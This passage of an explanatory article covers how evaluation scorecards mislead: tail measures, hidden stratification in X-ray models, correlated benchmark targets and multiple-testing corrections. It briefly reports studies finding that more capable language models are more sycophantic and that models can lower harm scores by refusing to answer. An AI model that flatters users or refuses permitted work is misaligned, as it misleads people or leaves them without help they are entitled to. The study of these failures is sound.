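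The reply does not apply to the 1,000-case example, because all the cases within a target are measured in the same unit. An evaluator can publish the worst errors next to the mean.

Percentages remove the units from errors on different targets, but a 40% larger error may be trivial for one target and disastrous for another. Evaluators can rescale the scores before averaging them, as Hugging Face's *How the scores are calculated* describes for a leaderboard of language models. Rescaling puts the scores in the same range, but equal differences in score may still not be equally important.

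However, counting wins also requires comparing different metrics. A reader who concludes from 95 small wins and five large losses that a system is better overall has to assume that each loss matters less than 19 times as much as each win. That may be true, but it needs an argument, especially when each loss is 40 times as large. If the sizes really can't be compared, the overall verdict is also in doubt, so it makes sense to list the five losses separately. Demšar does accept averages for related problems, such as databases on the same disease from different hospitals. Many scorecards contain groups of related targets, such as temperature at one height over 20 lead times.

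### Tail measures

A *tail measure* is a number computed from the worst cases only. Several are in use, and they can disagree about the same data. For the 1,000 cases above, the results are:

| Measure | Baseline | New system | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.009 | 0.959 | New |
| 99th percentile | 1.0 | 0.9 | New |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 1.9 | 6.8 | Baseline |
| Single worst case | 10 | 60 | Baseline |

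The 99th percentile is a *high quantile*, the smallest value that at least a given share *α* of the losses do not exceed:

$$q_\alpha=\min\{x:\ \text{at least a share }\alpha\text{ of the losses are}\le x\}$$

A high percentile of the errors, called *value at risk* in finance, doesn't depend on how large the errors beyond it are. The new system's 99th and 99.9th percentiles would both be 0.9 whether its worst error was 60 or six million.

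The *mean of the worst 1%* does respond to such errors. If $L_{(1)}\ge L_{(2)}\ge\dots$ are the losses in descending order and *m* is 1% of the number of cases, it equals

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}L_{(i)}$$

Here *m* is 10, so the baseline has (10 + 9 × 1.0)/10 = 1.9 and the new system has (60 + 9 × 0.9)/10 = 6.81. The reversal doesn't depend on choosing exactly 1%, since the baseline does better for any tail up to half of the cases. People in finance call this measure *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) or expected shortfall. Its weakness is that it depends on few cases. A single error contributes 6 of the 6.81, and a new sample of 1,000 cases might not contain one like it. The measure would also be about the same if all ten errors were 6.8.

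A *worst-group score* divides the cases into groups, averages the losses within each group and reports the worst average:

$$\max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}L_i$$

where $n_g$ is the number of cases in group *g*. This works well if the failures cluster in a small group that the evaluator knows about. If the bad case belongs to a group of 20, the group's mean error is 1.45 for the baseline and 3.86 for the new system. In a group of 600, averaging hides the failure again, and the new system wins with 0.999 against 1.015.

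Language models and agents can also respond differently each time they get the same task, so evaluators sometimes repeat each task *k* times. The *worst of k attempts* is the largest of the *k* losses, averaged over tasks. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of failing, the chance of at least one failure is $1-(1-p)^k$. A failure that occurs in 1% of attempts therefore has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in 100 attempts. Systems should only be compared at the same *k*, because more attempts make any unreliable system look worse.

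*Success on all k attempts*, or pass^k, is the share of tasks on which every attempt succeeds. If *T* is the number of tasks and $s_t$ is the chance of success on task *t*, its expected value is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t^{\,k}$$

An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has a pass^8 of 43%. An agent that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest has the same average success rate but a pass^8 of 90%. Pass^k differs from pass@k, which RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* defines as the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The first agent's pass@8 is almost 100%. Pass^k exposes unreliable behaviour, but it still counts a typing error and a deleted database as the same failure.

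All tail measures depend on which inputs the evaluator tests. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) defines a tail for a specific combination of model, metric and distribution of prompts. A model with a mild tail on everyday questions may have a severe one on questions from people in a crisis.

### Tail measures on real language models

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) compared 11 language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three other language models judged each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. *SHARP* combined these judgements into one harm score, then reported each model's mean score and the mean of its worst 5%, about 45 prompts.

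Of two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly better mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463, where lower is better) but a worse tail (3.78 against 3.50). The 1,000-case example has the same pattern, but these two models nearly tie on both measures, and Abhishek and colleagues warn that their data can't separate some models with similar tails.

The other nine models come in the same order by either measure. Abhishek and colleagues conclude that averages hide most of the worst behaviour, but their own table gives this only weak support, since a reader could have predicted the tail ranking almost perfectly from the means alone. The means also differ more in relative terms, with a 14-fold range against a five-fold range for the tails. Tail measures matter most when the two rankings differ, and an evaluator has to compute them to find out whether they do.

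### When expected loss is too lenient

If evaluators could put a number on the severity of every failure, they could compute the *risk* directly:

$$\text{risk}=\sum_i p_i\,s_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of failure *i* and $s_i$ its severity. This is the expected loss, and it avoids the main defect of a win rate because a rare failure counts in full if it is severe enough.

The result is only as good as the severity scale. Rabanser and colleagues use this kind of formula for AI agents, with severities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high. On that scale, four minor violations count as much as one catastrophe. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere can't offset poor safety.

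Even with a perfect scale for losses, expected loss understates the severity of a failure that prevents all later gains. Suppose a firm earns 1 million a day, pays out its profits and holds reserves of 400 million. Each day it has a one in 1,000 chance of losing 500 million, which would bankrupt it. Its expected result is a gain of about half a million a day, but its chance of surviving 1,000 days is only 37%. The average result across many such firms would look healthy even as most of them went bankrupt. Taleb therefore adds a survival condition to his payoff formula, which sets all later gains to zero once the total falls below a certain level.

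Expected loss is also too lenient if the people who benefit aren't the ones who suffer. If a change saves a million users a minute each but kills one person, the total benefit could still exceed the total harm. Regulators often set a separate limit for such harms. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which an airline can't offset with shorter delays.

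Abhishek and colleagues propose a limit of this kind for language models. A buyer would first exclude every model whose worst-5% score exceeds a chosen tolerance, whatever its mean. A strict limit has drawbacks, however. As they acknowledge, a model can get a low harm score by refusing to answer. A hospital that rejected every system that exceeded the limit might also keep an older one that harms more patients in total.

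### Hidden stratification in medical imaging

The best-documented case of an average hiding dangerous failures comes from radiology. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model for detecting 14 conditions in chest X-rays. One of these is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which can be fatal if untreated. Doctors usually treat it with a chest drain, a tube visible on the X-ray.

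The model had an AUC of 0.87 for pneumothorax. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain. The team then labelled all the pneumothorax cases in the test set for drains and found that 80% had one. The AUC was 0.94 for these patients and 0.77 for those without a drain. The model had apparently learned to use the drain, a sign that doctors had already treated the patient, as a clue, so it did worse on untreated patients who still needed help.

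Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this *hidden stratification*, meaning that performance differs between groups in the data that nobody has labelled. It also occurred in a model that detects hip fractures with an overall AUC of 0.994. The model found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which doctors are most likely to need help with. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, so they had little effect on the average.

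A large gap isn't always dangerous. A third model, which sorts X-rays of limbs into normal and abnormal, had an AUC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues think this gap hardly matters clinically, because the disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding. This failure would have ranked as slightly worse on a worst-group score than the one on untreated collapsed lungs.

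Later work confirmed the effect of the drains. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) tested several models on 3,062 X-rays from a hospital in Munich. One had an AUC of 0.767 for patients with drains and 0.601 for those without, which isn't much better than guessing. Their final model, trained on images in which people had outlined the edge of the collapsed lung, scored 0.892 and 0.831. The outlines probably helped the model rely on the lung instead of the drain, but it was also trained on images from more hospitals, including a small number of images from the one that supplied the test cases.

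Some systems do perform well when researchers check their subgroups. One commercial model for chest X-rays had beaten radiologists on 94% of 124 findings, a win rate similar to those in weather forecasting. In *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance*, Tang, Seah and colleagues (2023) tested how well the model judges whether tubes and catheters are placed correctly. Several of them worked for the company that sells it. The model did well in most subgroups, but its AUC was lowest for a thin catheter inserted through the arm. All ten badly placed breathing tubes that it missed were in patients who also had a feeding tube or another instrument in the gullet, and these patients might be another hidden group.

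Checks like these require someone to think of the right groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find the groups automatically by clustering images according to the model's internal features. For collapsed lungs, 17% of patients in the cluster with many errors had drains, compared with 84% in the cluster with few errors. On the X-rays of limbs, the method failed to separate the groups.

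*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports more success with a newer clustering method. In chest X-rays, the method found groups in which a model's accuracy was below 60%, while most groups were around 90%. Dividing the same patients by recorded attributes such as age and sex revealed no gap of that size. In images of skin lesions, it found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions on which accuracy was 5%. With so few malignant lesions, nearly all the errors must have been false alarms. The method also groups images partly by the model's predictions, which makes it easier to collect false alarms in one cluster.

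The problem is still open in 2026. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the standard methods for training a model to do well on its worst group require group labels, or at least a good approximation of them, and hospital records often lack the necessary information. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that clustering may fail too, because training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant differences between images, such as how a machine recorded them. If one of those differences causes errors, the network's internal features may retain too little information about it for clustering to detect.

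Language models have similar weak spots. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study in which open-source models missed about 60% of rare diseases, even though the prompts described their symptoms. An average over ordinary medical questions would barely change if that figure were 10% or 90%, because few of those questions concern rare diseases.

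## How many independent results a scorecard contains

GraphCast's 1,380 targets all rest on the same 729 or 730 forecasts from a single year, so a 90% win rate across them is weaker evidence than the number of targets suggests. If the weather of 2018 happened to suit GraphCast, that could have helped it in many rows of the scorecard at once.

The targets are also physically linked. A forecast that puts a storm 300 km too far east gets the pressure, wind and temperature wrong at many heights, and it will probably still have the storm in the wrong place 12 hours later. One misplaced storm therefore raises the error on dozens of targets.

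### The effective number of targets

The *effective number of targets* is how many independent targets would carry as much information as the correlated ones reported. It has a simple formula if all the targets are equally correlated.

Imagine repeating the whole comparison on many different samples of weather. In each repetition, let $Y_i$ be 1 if the new system wins target *i* and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that every target has the same chance *p* of a win, and that any two of these win indicators have the same correlation *r*. Each indicator then has a variance of $p(1-p)$, and any two have a covariance of $r\,p(1-p)$. The variance of the win rate adds up *m* variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances:

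$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{W}{m}\right)=\frac{m\,p(1-p)+m(m-1)\,r\,p(1-p)}{m^2}=\frac{p(1-p)}{m}\,\big[1+(m-1)r\big]$$

With *n* independent targets the variance would be $p(1-p)/n$. The two are equal when *n* is

$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+(m-1)r}$$

For 1,380 targets, the effective number of independent results is about 10 at *r* = 0.1 and about 2 at *r* = 0.5. As the number of targets grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so at *r* = 0.1 a million targets would be equivalent to no more than ten independent ones.

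These values of *r* are illustrative. The relevant correlation is between wins across different samples of weather, which differs from the correlation between errors. Real correlations vary from pair to pair, so *r* stands for their average.

Correlation can make a win rate vary much more by chance. If two systems were equally good and the 1,380 targets were independent, the win rate would have a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points around 50%. At *r* = 0.5 the standard deviation would be 35 points, so luck alone could easily produce a win rate of 90%. Lam and colleagues also tested each target separately over the year's forecasts and found nearly all of GraphCast's wins significant, so the case for GraphCast doesn't depend on the count. Those tests are good evidence that GraphCast was better in 2018, but they don't amount to some 1,240 independent confirmations.

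The same formula applies to other correlated yes-or-no results. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives it for repeated answers from a language model, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) uses it for panels of AI judges. Nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent votes, which implies an average correlation of about 0.44 between their errors.

### The participation ratio

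Researchers who want to know how many different things a set of metrics measures often use the *participation ratio* instead. They start with a table of the correlations between all pairs of metrics and calculate its eigenvalues, $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$, which show how much of the total variation lies along each of several uncorrelated directions. The participation ratio is

$$\text{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

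If all the variation lies along one direction, the ratio is 1. If it is spread equally over *K* directions, the ratio is *K*.

If every pair of ten metrics has a correlation of 0.8, the correlation matrix has one eigenvalue of 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2 and nine of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The eigenvalues sum to 10 and their squares sum to 67.6, so the participation ratio is 10²/67.6, or about 1.5. The formula for the effective number gives 10/8.2, or about 1.2.

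The gap can be much wider. *Designing Independent Variation* (2026), a paper on price experiments, points out that with equal correlations the participation ratio is $m/(1+(m-1)r^2)$, with *r* squared. For 1,380 targets the two formulas give:

| Correlation *r* | Effective number of targets | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 93 | 1,213 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 93 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |

At *r* = 0.1, most of the variation in each target is specific to that target, so the participation ratio is fairly high. Averaging over all 1,380 targets mostly cancels this variation but leaves the small part that the targets share, so the result is no more precise than an average over ten independent targets.

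So the effective number is the right one for judging how far luck could have shifted a win rate, and the participation ratio is better for judging how broad a set of metrics is. The correlations usually come from different data too. For the effective number, they are calculated across cases for the same two systems, whereas benchmark studies usually calculate them across many models.

### Four independent weather scores

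Geer measured how much ECMWF's forecast scores overlap. Over two and a half years, he compared two scientifically identical versions of the forecasting system that differed only in tiny rounding errors. Any difference between their scores was due to chance, so the correlations between these differences show which scores vary together by chance.

He used the error in five-day forecasts of the height of the 500 hPa surface as his reference. Scores for other heights in the lower atmosphere correlated with it, though less closely near the ground. Wind errors and anomaly correlation, another common measure of forecast quality, added little new information. Relative humidity was the most distinct, with a correlation of around 0.5.

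Correlations across lead times were weaker. An advantage at day five usually lasted into day six, but day five's correlation with day one or day ten was 0.1 or less. Geer ignored correlations that small and counted two independent scores in each hemisphere, one for days three to six and one for days seven to ten. Scores in the two hemispheres were uncorrelated, so the total was four.

This count leaves out the tropics, the stratosphere and the first three days, where systematic errors complicate the comparison. GraphCast's scorecard covers all of these, plus humidity, so it probably contains more than four independent results. But 600 of its targets are for wind, temperature and geopotential at 200 hPa or lower in the atmosphere, at least three days ahead. Geer's findings suggest these 600 contain only a handful of independent results. The true number may be somewhat higher, because GraphCast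 and HRES work very differently and their strengths could vary more with height than those of two nearly identical systems.

Geer also warns against reading much into a run of small gains. Random noise can produce an improvement over three or four forecast days in a row, which looks like repeated confirmation on a scorecard.

### Overlap among language-model benchmarks

Language-model benchmarks also overlap heavily. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) applied the participation ratio to 22 benchmarks and benchmark collections. They put the results in a table with a row for each task and a column for each model, then subtracted each row's average to remove differences in difficulty. They calculated the participation ratio from the table's squared singular values, which play the same role as eigenvalues.

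One of their cases was the second version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which gives each model six scores. Across 4,576 models, the participation ratio was only 1.7. Two of the benchmarks, BBH for reasoning and MMLU-Pro for knowledge, ranked the models almost identically (correlation 0.96). Removing MMLU-Pro changed the ratio by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, a test of following instructions, changed it by 0.30.

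Sha and Zhao call their measure a screening statistic and warn against reading it as a literal count of abilities. It depends on which models are in the table, and for the six scores it ranged from 1.49 to 2.20 across seven subgroups of models. It also tends to be too high when the data consist of passes and failures. The measure was 29 for BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, but only about eight directions stood out from random noise, and only two or three appeared reliably when Sha and Zhao split the models into halves.

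Other studies find a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variation in ten common benchmarks across 156 models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the first component explains 90% of the variation in five benchmarks across 19 models and the second explains 7%, which gives a participation ratio of about 1.2.

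It's less clear what this common factor is. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it is largely a stand-in for model size, since larger models do better on almost everything. If so, benchmarks should overlap less when the models are closer in quality. Sha and Zhao's results give this some support. When they sorted the leaderboard by overall score, the participation ratio was 1.4 among upper-middle models but 2.5 among the strongest. A scorecard comparing two leading models may therefore contain more independent information than the figure of 1.7 suggests.

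Some of the overlap comes from the format of the benchmarks. Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks Through Perplexity in the Wild*, compared 89 benchmarks on 32 models. Results on the history and chemistry tests in MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exams, agreed more closely with each other than results on the MMLU history test did with those on a history test from elsewhere. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared subject did. A model that is good at multiple-choice questions can win many targets for that reason alone.

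### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Adding safety benchmarks to a scorecard may not broaden it, because some of them mostly measure general capability again. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score for each model, using the direction along which the models' scores differed most. This direction explained about 71% of the variation in scores among chat models. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability.

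The correlation with capability was 82% for ETHICS, which tests knowledge of everyday moral norms, and 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. It was −67% for a test of *sycophancy*, the tendency to repeat the answer the user prefers, so more capable models were generally more sycophantic. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post summarising the study, says that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability.

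Suppose a developer compares a stronger model with a weaker one on the 12 capability benchmarks, ETHICS, TruthfulQA and the sycophancy test. The stronger model could easily win on all but the sycophancy test, for a win rate of 14 out of 15, or 93%. Most of those wins would reflect the same general ability, and the only loss would be on sycophancy, which makes the model less trustworthy.

The models in this study are now old, but Desai and colleagues found similar problems in 2026 across 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ questions describe ambiguous situations in which the right answer is that nobody can tell, so a model can fail through poor reasoning as well as prejudice. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release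 a model.

But many safety benchmarks measure something different from capability and from one another. Desai and colleagues found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so a gain on one kind of test often comes with a loss on the other. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran three safety benchmarks for AI agents on the same 18 models and found a median correlation of 0.22 between benchmarks. If every pair had that correlation, the participation ratio would be about 2.7 out of 3, compared with 1.7 out of 6 for the Open LLM Leaderboard.

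Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best score of the 18 models for not carrying out harmful tasks. It was also the worst at recognising harmless behaviour in records of other agents' actions, getting 4% of those cases right. An agent can score well on the harmful tasks because it is too weak to complete them, so the good score may be poor evidence of the model's safety.

Correlations based on a few models are unreliable. Wang and colleagues first found a correlation of −0.64 between two of the benchmarks across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation across all 18 models was +0.02.

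### A danger in a single cell

Correlated targets can make a scorecard look far more thorough than it is. Hundreds of targets may reflect the same strength, while a separate danger affects only one. A loss on that one target lowers a win rate over 1,380 targets by only 0.07 percentage points.

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests how well models use software tools, is a real example of this imbalance. Sha and Zhao found that its 20 categories fall into seven groups. Six categories test calling several functions, and three test simple calls in different programming languages. A category that tests whether a model refrains from calling a tool when no available tool is suitable forms its own group and correlates negatively with most of the others. A model that calls tools too often could lose that category and still win most of the 20. That loss could matter more than all the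 wins if the model can delete files or send payments.

The participation ratio wouldn't reveal such a target either. Adding one completely independent metric to 1,000 metrics with pairwise correlations of 0.8 raises the ratio only from 1.562 to 1.565, although the new metric may be the only one that detects a certain failure. To find that metric, an evaluator has to look at the individual correlations.

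Even a high correlation doesn't prove that a target is redundant. Sha and Zhao acknowledge that two tasks may require different abilities that current models happen to have or lack together. This is especially a problem for rare failures, because the average scores on two tests can correlate almost perfectly across models even if only one test includes the cases that cause a disaster.

### When agreement is still useful

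Overlapping metrics aren't a waste of effort. Kearns argues that any one benchmark is an imperfect measure of an ability such as mathematical reasoning, and that combining many of them should give a better estimate. Psychologists have a formula for this, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. If *m* tests have a correlation of *r* across the people or models who take them, and whatever they share is the ability in question, the share of the variation in their average that reflects this ability is

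$$\frac{m\,r}{1+(m-1)r}$$

When ten tests correlate with each other at *r* = 0.8, a single test has a reliability of 0.80 and the average of all ten has a reliability of 0.98. So ten benchmarks with a participation ratio of only 1.5 can still measure one ability very well.

In weather forecasts, wind, temperature and pressure at neighbouring heights depend on one another physically, so GraphCast's gains in all of them support one another but don't count as separate results.

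Averaging only removes errors that differ from one metric to the next. If ten benchmarks all reward skill at multiple-choice questions, their average does too. GraphCast's targets all use weather from 2018, so a second year of forecasts would test its lead better than another thousand targets from the same year.

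## Testing many targets at once: false gains and missed harms

When two systems are equally good, one will still score higher on almost every target by luck. A significance test checks whether a difference is larger than luck would usually produce. It works well on a single target, but a scorecard like GraphCast's involves 1,380 tests, and some of their results will be wrong.

### Testing one target

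For each forecast, the evaluator subtracts the baseline's error from the new system's error. If $\bar d$ is the average of these differences, *s* their standard deviation and *n* the number of forecasts, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt n}$$

If the systems are equally good and the differences are independent, *z* falls outside ±1.96 in 5% of large samples. This 5% is the significance level, *α*. The *p-value* is the chance that two equally good systems would differ by at least as much as these two did.

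Geer tested a change that should make ECMWF's forecasts worse. The forecasts used temperature measurements from seven satellites with the same type of microwave sensor, and he left out one satellite for two and a half years of test forecasts. The average error of five-day forecasts rose by 0.18 metres, and the differences in error had a standard deviation of 1.76 metres over about 1,875 forecasts. This gives *z* above 4, so the loss is almost certainly real, although the error grew by only about 0.5%.

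### How false positives add up

If there is no true difference on any of *m* targets and the tests are independent, all of them give the right answer with probability $(1-\alpha)^m$. The chance of at least one false positive, the *family-wise error rate*, is therefore

$$1-(1-\alpha)^m$$

If two systems don't differ on any target and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 19% for four tests, 34% for eight and practically 100% for 1,380. On average, 69 of the 1,380 tests would be significant, about half in favour of each system. Correlation between the targets doesn't change this average, but it makes false positives cluster, so one scorecard might have none and another several hundred.

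Geer counts four independent tests per experiment, so even a scientist who compares only two new versions with the old one has a 34% chance of at least one false result.

He checked this with two scientifically identical versions of the forecasting system. They ran on different numbers of processors, so their rounding errors differed. He divided their forecasts into eight blocks of 230, each nearly four months long. In five of the eight, an ordinary test showed a "significant" improvement at one or more lead times.

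Part of the reason is that successive forecasts, 12 hours apart, share much of the same weather. The differences between the two versions had a correlation of 0.15 from one forecast to the next, so 230 forecasts contained less information than the test assumed. Geer found that the confidence range had to be about 22% wider to correct for this. After the correction, only one of the eight blocks still had a significant result in the northern hemisphere. He counted 16 independent tests across those blocks, which gives a 56% chance of at least one false positive, so one significant result would be unsurprising by chance alone.

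Such results can easily pass for scientific findings. Geer mentions a set of experiments that researchers had to repeat because of a compiler bug. When they did, a significant effect on seven-day forecasts moved from the northern hemisphere to the southern.

### Three corrections on the same results

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides *α* by the number of tests. The *Šidák correction* is slightly less strict and gives exactly the desired family-wise error rate when the tests are independent. It requires each p-value to be no larger than

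$$1-(1-\alpha)^{1/m}$$

*Holm's method* ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with *α/m*, the next with *α/(m − 1)* and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below *α* however the tests are correlated.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It compares the p-value at rank *k* with *kα/m*, finds the last one that is within its limit, and accepts that result and every result above it in the ranking. For six invented p-values and *α* = 5%, the limits are:

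| Rank | p-value | Šidák limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.0085 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.0085 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | 0.026 | 0.0085 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 4 | 0.032 | 0.0085 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.0085 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 6 | 0.300 | 0.0085 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Significant results | 5 without correction | 1 | 2 | 4 |

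The third result counts as significant under Benjamini–Hochberg even though it exceeds its own limit, because the fourth is within its limit.

Šidák or Holm is appropriate when a single false positive would be serious. But Verhoeven, Simonsen and McIntyre (2005), in *Implementing false discovery rate control*, warn that guarding against even one false positive can leave each test with too little chance of detecting a real effect. In a list of a thousand wins, a small share of false ones matters little, so controlling the false discovery rate is usually more sensible.

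### Maps dotted with significant points

Climate scientists have the same problem with maps. They often test each grid point separately and put a dot wherever the result is significant. Wilks (2016), in *The Stippling Shows Statistically Significant Gridpoints*, argues that this practice almost certainly overstates the results, and that reviewers and editors shouldn't accept it. Neighbouring points have similar weather, so false positives form patches that look like physical features, and researchers are tempted to invent explanations for them.

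*Controlling the proportion of falsely-rejected hypotheses* discusses a study that looked for trends over 51 years at 3,024 points in the northern hemisphere. If there were no trend anywhere, about 151 points would still pass a test at the 5% level. An older method, which tests all the points together, found clear evidence of change but couldn't show where. Wilks recommends controlling the false discovery rate, which limits the share of flagged points that are false, takes little computing and is only modestly sensitive to correlation between neighbouring points. A recent reply, *The Stippled Gridpoints are Statistically Significant* (2026), cautions that corrections are not always straightforward to apply, because real signals in such data are often spatially coherent too.

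A weather scorecard resembles one of these maps, with heights and lead times in place of latitude and longitude. A block of green cells may be a real improvement or a single chance result that also appears in neighbouring cells.

### Simultaneous confidence bands

A corrected test still gives only a yes or a no. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (Pohle, Zahn and Lerch, 2026) presents a method that also shows how large each gain or loss might be. It uses the *skill score*, which is 1 minus the new system's average error score divided by the baseline's. A skill score of 0.1 means the new system's average error score is 10% lower than the baseline's, and a negative skill score means it is higher.

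An ordinary confidence interval for target *j* is

$$\widehat{SS}_j \pm c\,\hat\sigma_j$$

where $\widehat{SS}_j$ is the measured skill score, $\hat\sigma_j$ is its standard error and *c* is 1.645 for 90% confidence. Each interval has a 90% chance of containing the true value, but the chance that all of them do is usually much lower. A *simultaneous band* uses a larger *c*, so that all the intervals contain their true values at once with a probability of about 90% or more.

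Pohle and colleagues choose *c* in two ways. The Bonferroni band divides the permitted error equally among the targets, which makes *c* about 2.9 for 31 targets and 4.0 for 1,380, so the band stays narrow enough to be useful even for a very long scorecard. The *sup-t* band accounts for correlation. They repeatedly resample the scores in blocks of consecutive days, recalculate every skill score and record the largest standardised deviation on any target. They then set *c* to the value that 90% of these maxima do not exceed.

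The sup-t band is narrower than the Bonferroni band when targets are strongly correlated. Pohle and colleagues still recommend the Bonferroni band for weather and other time series, because standard error estimates tend to be too small there and the band's extra width partly compensates.

They applied it to temperature forecasts for Europe in 2022, comparing ECMWF's ensemble with Pangu-Weather, whose single-value forecasts another program had converted to probabilities. Pangu-Weather was significantly better up to about 100 hours ahead and ECMWF beyond about 150 hours, with no significant difference in between. A win rate over the 31 lead times would have merged the early gain and the late loss into one number.

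The method is less reliable when there are many targets and few forecasts. In simulations with 400 scores, 400 points in time and strong dependence between consecutive times, a nominal 90% band contained all the true values only about 80% of the time. Pohle and colleagues also drew maps with 35,200 grid points, but they treat those as exploratory because their theory doesn't cover so many targets. GraphCast's scorecard has more targets than forecasts, so interpreting a band around it would require similar caution.

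### Comparing several language models

Multiple testing also affects leaderboards, because comparing every pair of *K* models takes *K(K − 1)/2* tests. Four models require six tests. If those tests were independent and each had a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false difference would be 26%. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and found a 19% chance. This is lower because the six tests share models and questions, but it is still almost four times the nominal 5%.

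He then compared six real models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did after Holm's correction. He recommends first testing whether the models differ at all, and comparing pairs only if they do.

Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, did something similar with the published MMLU scores of nine older models. Ranking them involves 36 pairwise comparisons. After correction with Holm's method, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant, including the 0.8 points between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three would probably have been significant in separate, uncorrected tests. Chandrahas didn't have the answers to individual questions, so the analysis treated the models as if they had answered different sets of questions. A test on the actual answers might separate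 more of the models.

### What luck can't explain

Multiple testing does not explain GraphCast's 90% win rate. Chance would produce about 35 significant wins on average, and GraphCast had about 1,240. Luck could produce that many only if the targets were strongly correlated.

A high share of significant wins is much better evidence than the same share of wins of any size. If two systems are equally good on every target, each valid test has a 2.5% chance of a significant win for the new one, so the average share of such wins is 2.5%, however correlated the targets are. The share can't often be far above its average, and the chance that it reaches 90% is at most 2.5/90, or just under 3%. For wins of any size, the average share is 50% and the same limit is 50/90, or 56%, which is too high to rule out chance.

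### When a correction hides a harm

Missing a real loss is more dangerous for safety than reporting a false gain. Correcting for multiple tests makes every difference harder to establish, including losses. Suppose a test on one target has an 80% chance of detecting a particular loss. A Bonferroni correction for ten targets lowers that chance to 50%, and a correction for 1,380 targets lowers it to about 9%.

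Even without a correction, a test on a small sample can miss real harm. When Geer divided the forecasts with the missing satellite sensor into 31 blocks of 60, the loss was statistically significant in only five. Someone who ran only one of the other 26 blocks might have concluded that the sensor was useless. He estimates that detecting a change of 0.5% takes 424 forecasts for a single test and 674 with a correction for four tests. After a year of testing, ECMWF still couldn't tell a 0.2% improvement from a 0.2% loss.

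"No significant difference" can mean that two systems are nearly the same or that the data are too weak to tell. A confidence interval helps distinguish the two cases. In an economic example from Pohle and colleagues, a new forecasting model was 1.8% better than the old one, and the difference was not significant. The 90% interval ran from 14% worse to 18% better, which is too wide to show that the models were nearly the same.

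A developer who releases any model that isn't significantly worse can get more models released by using weaker tests. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated this rule in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*. They considered a new model harmful if its average score fell by more than 0.02 in any group of cases. With one group of 512 cases and a true loss of 0.022, the rule released the harmful model 93% of the time. With 31 more groups, all of which had improved, and a correction for 32 tests, it released the model 99.7% of the time, because the correction made the safety check easier to pass.

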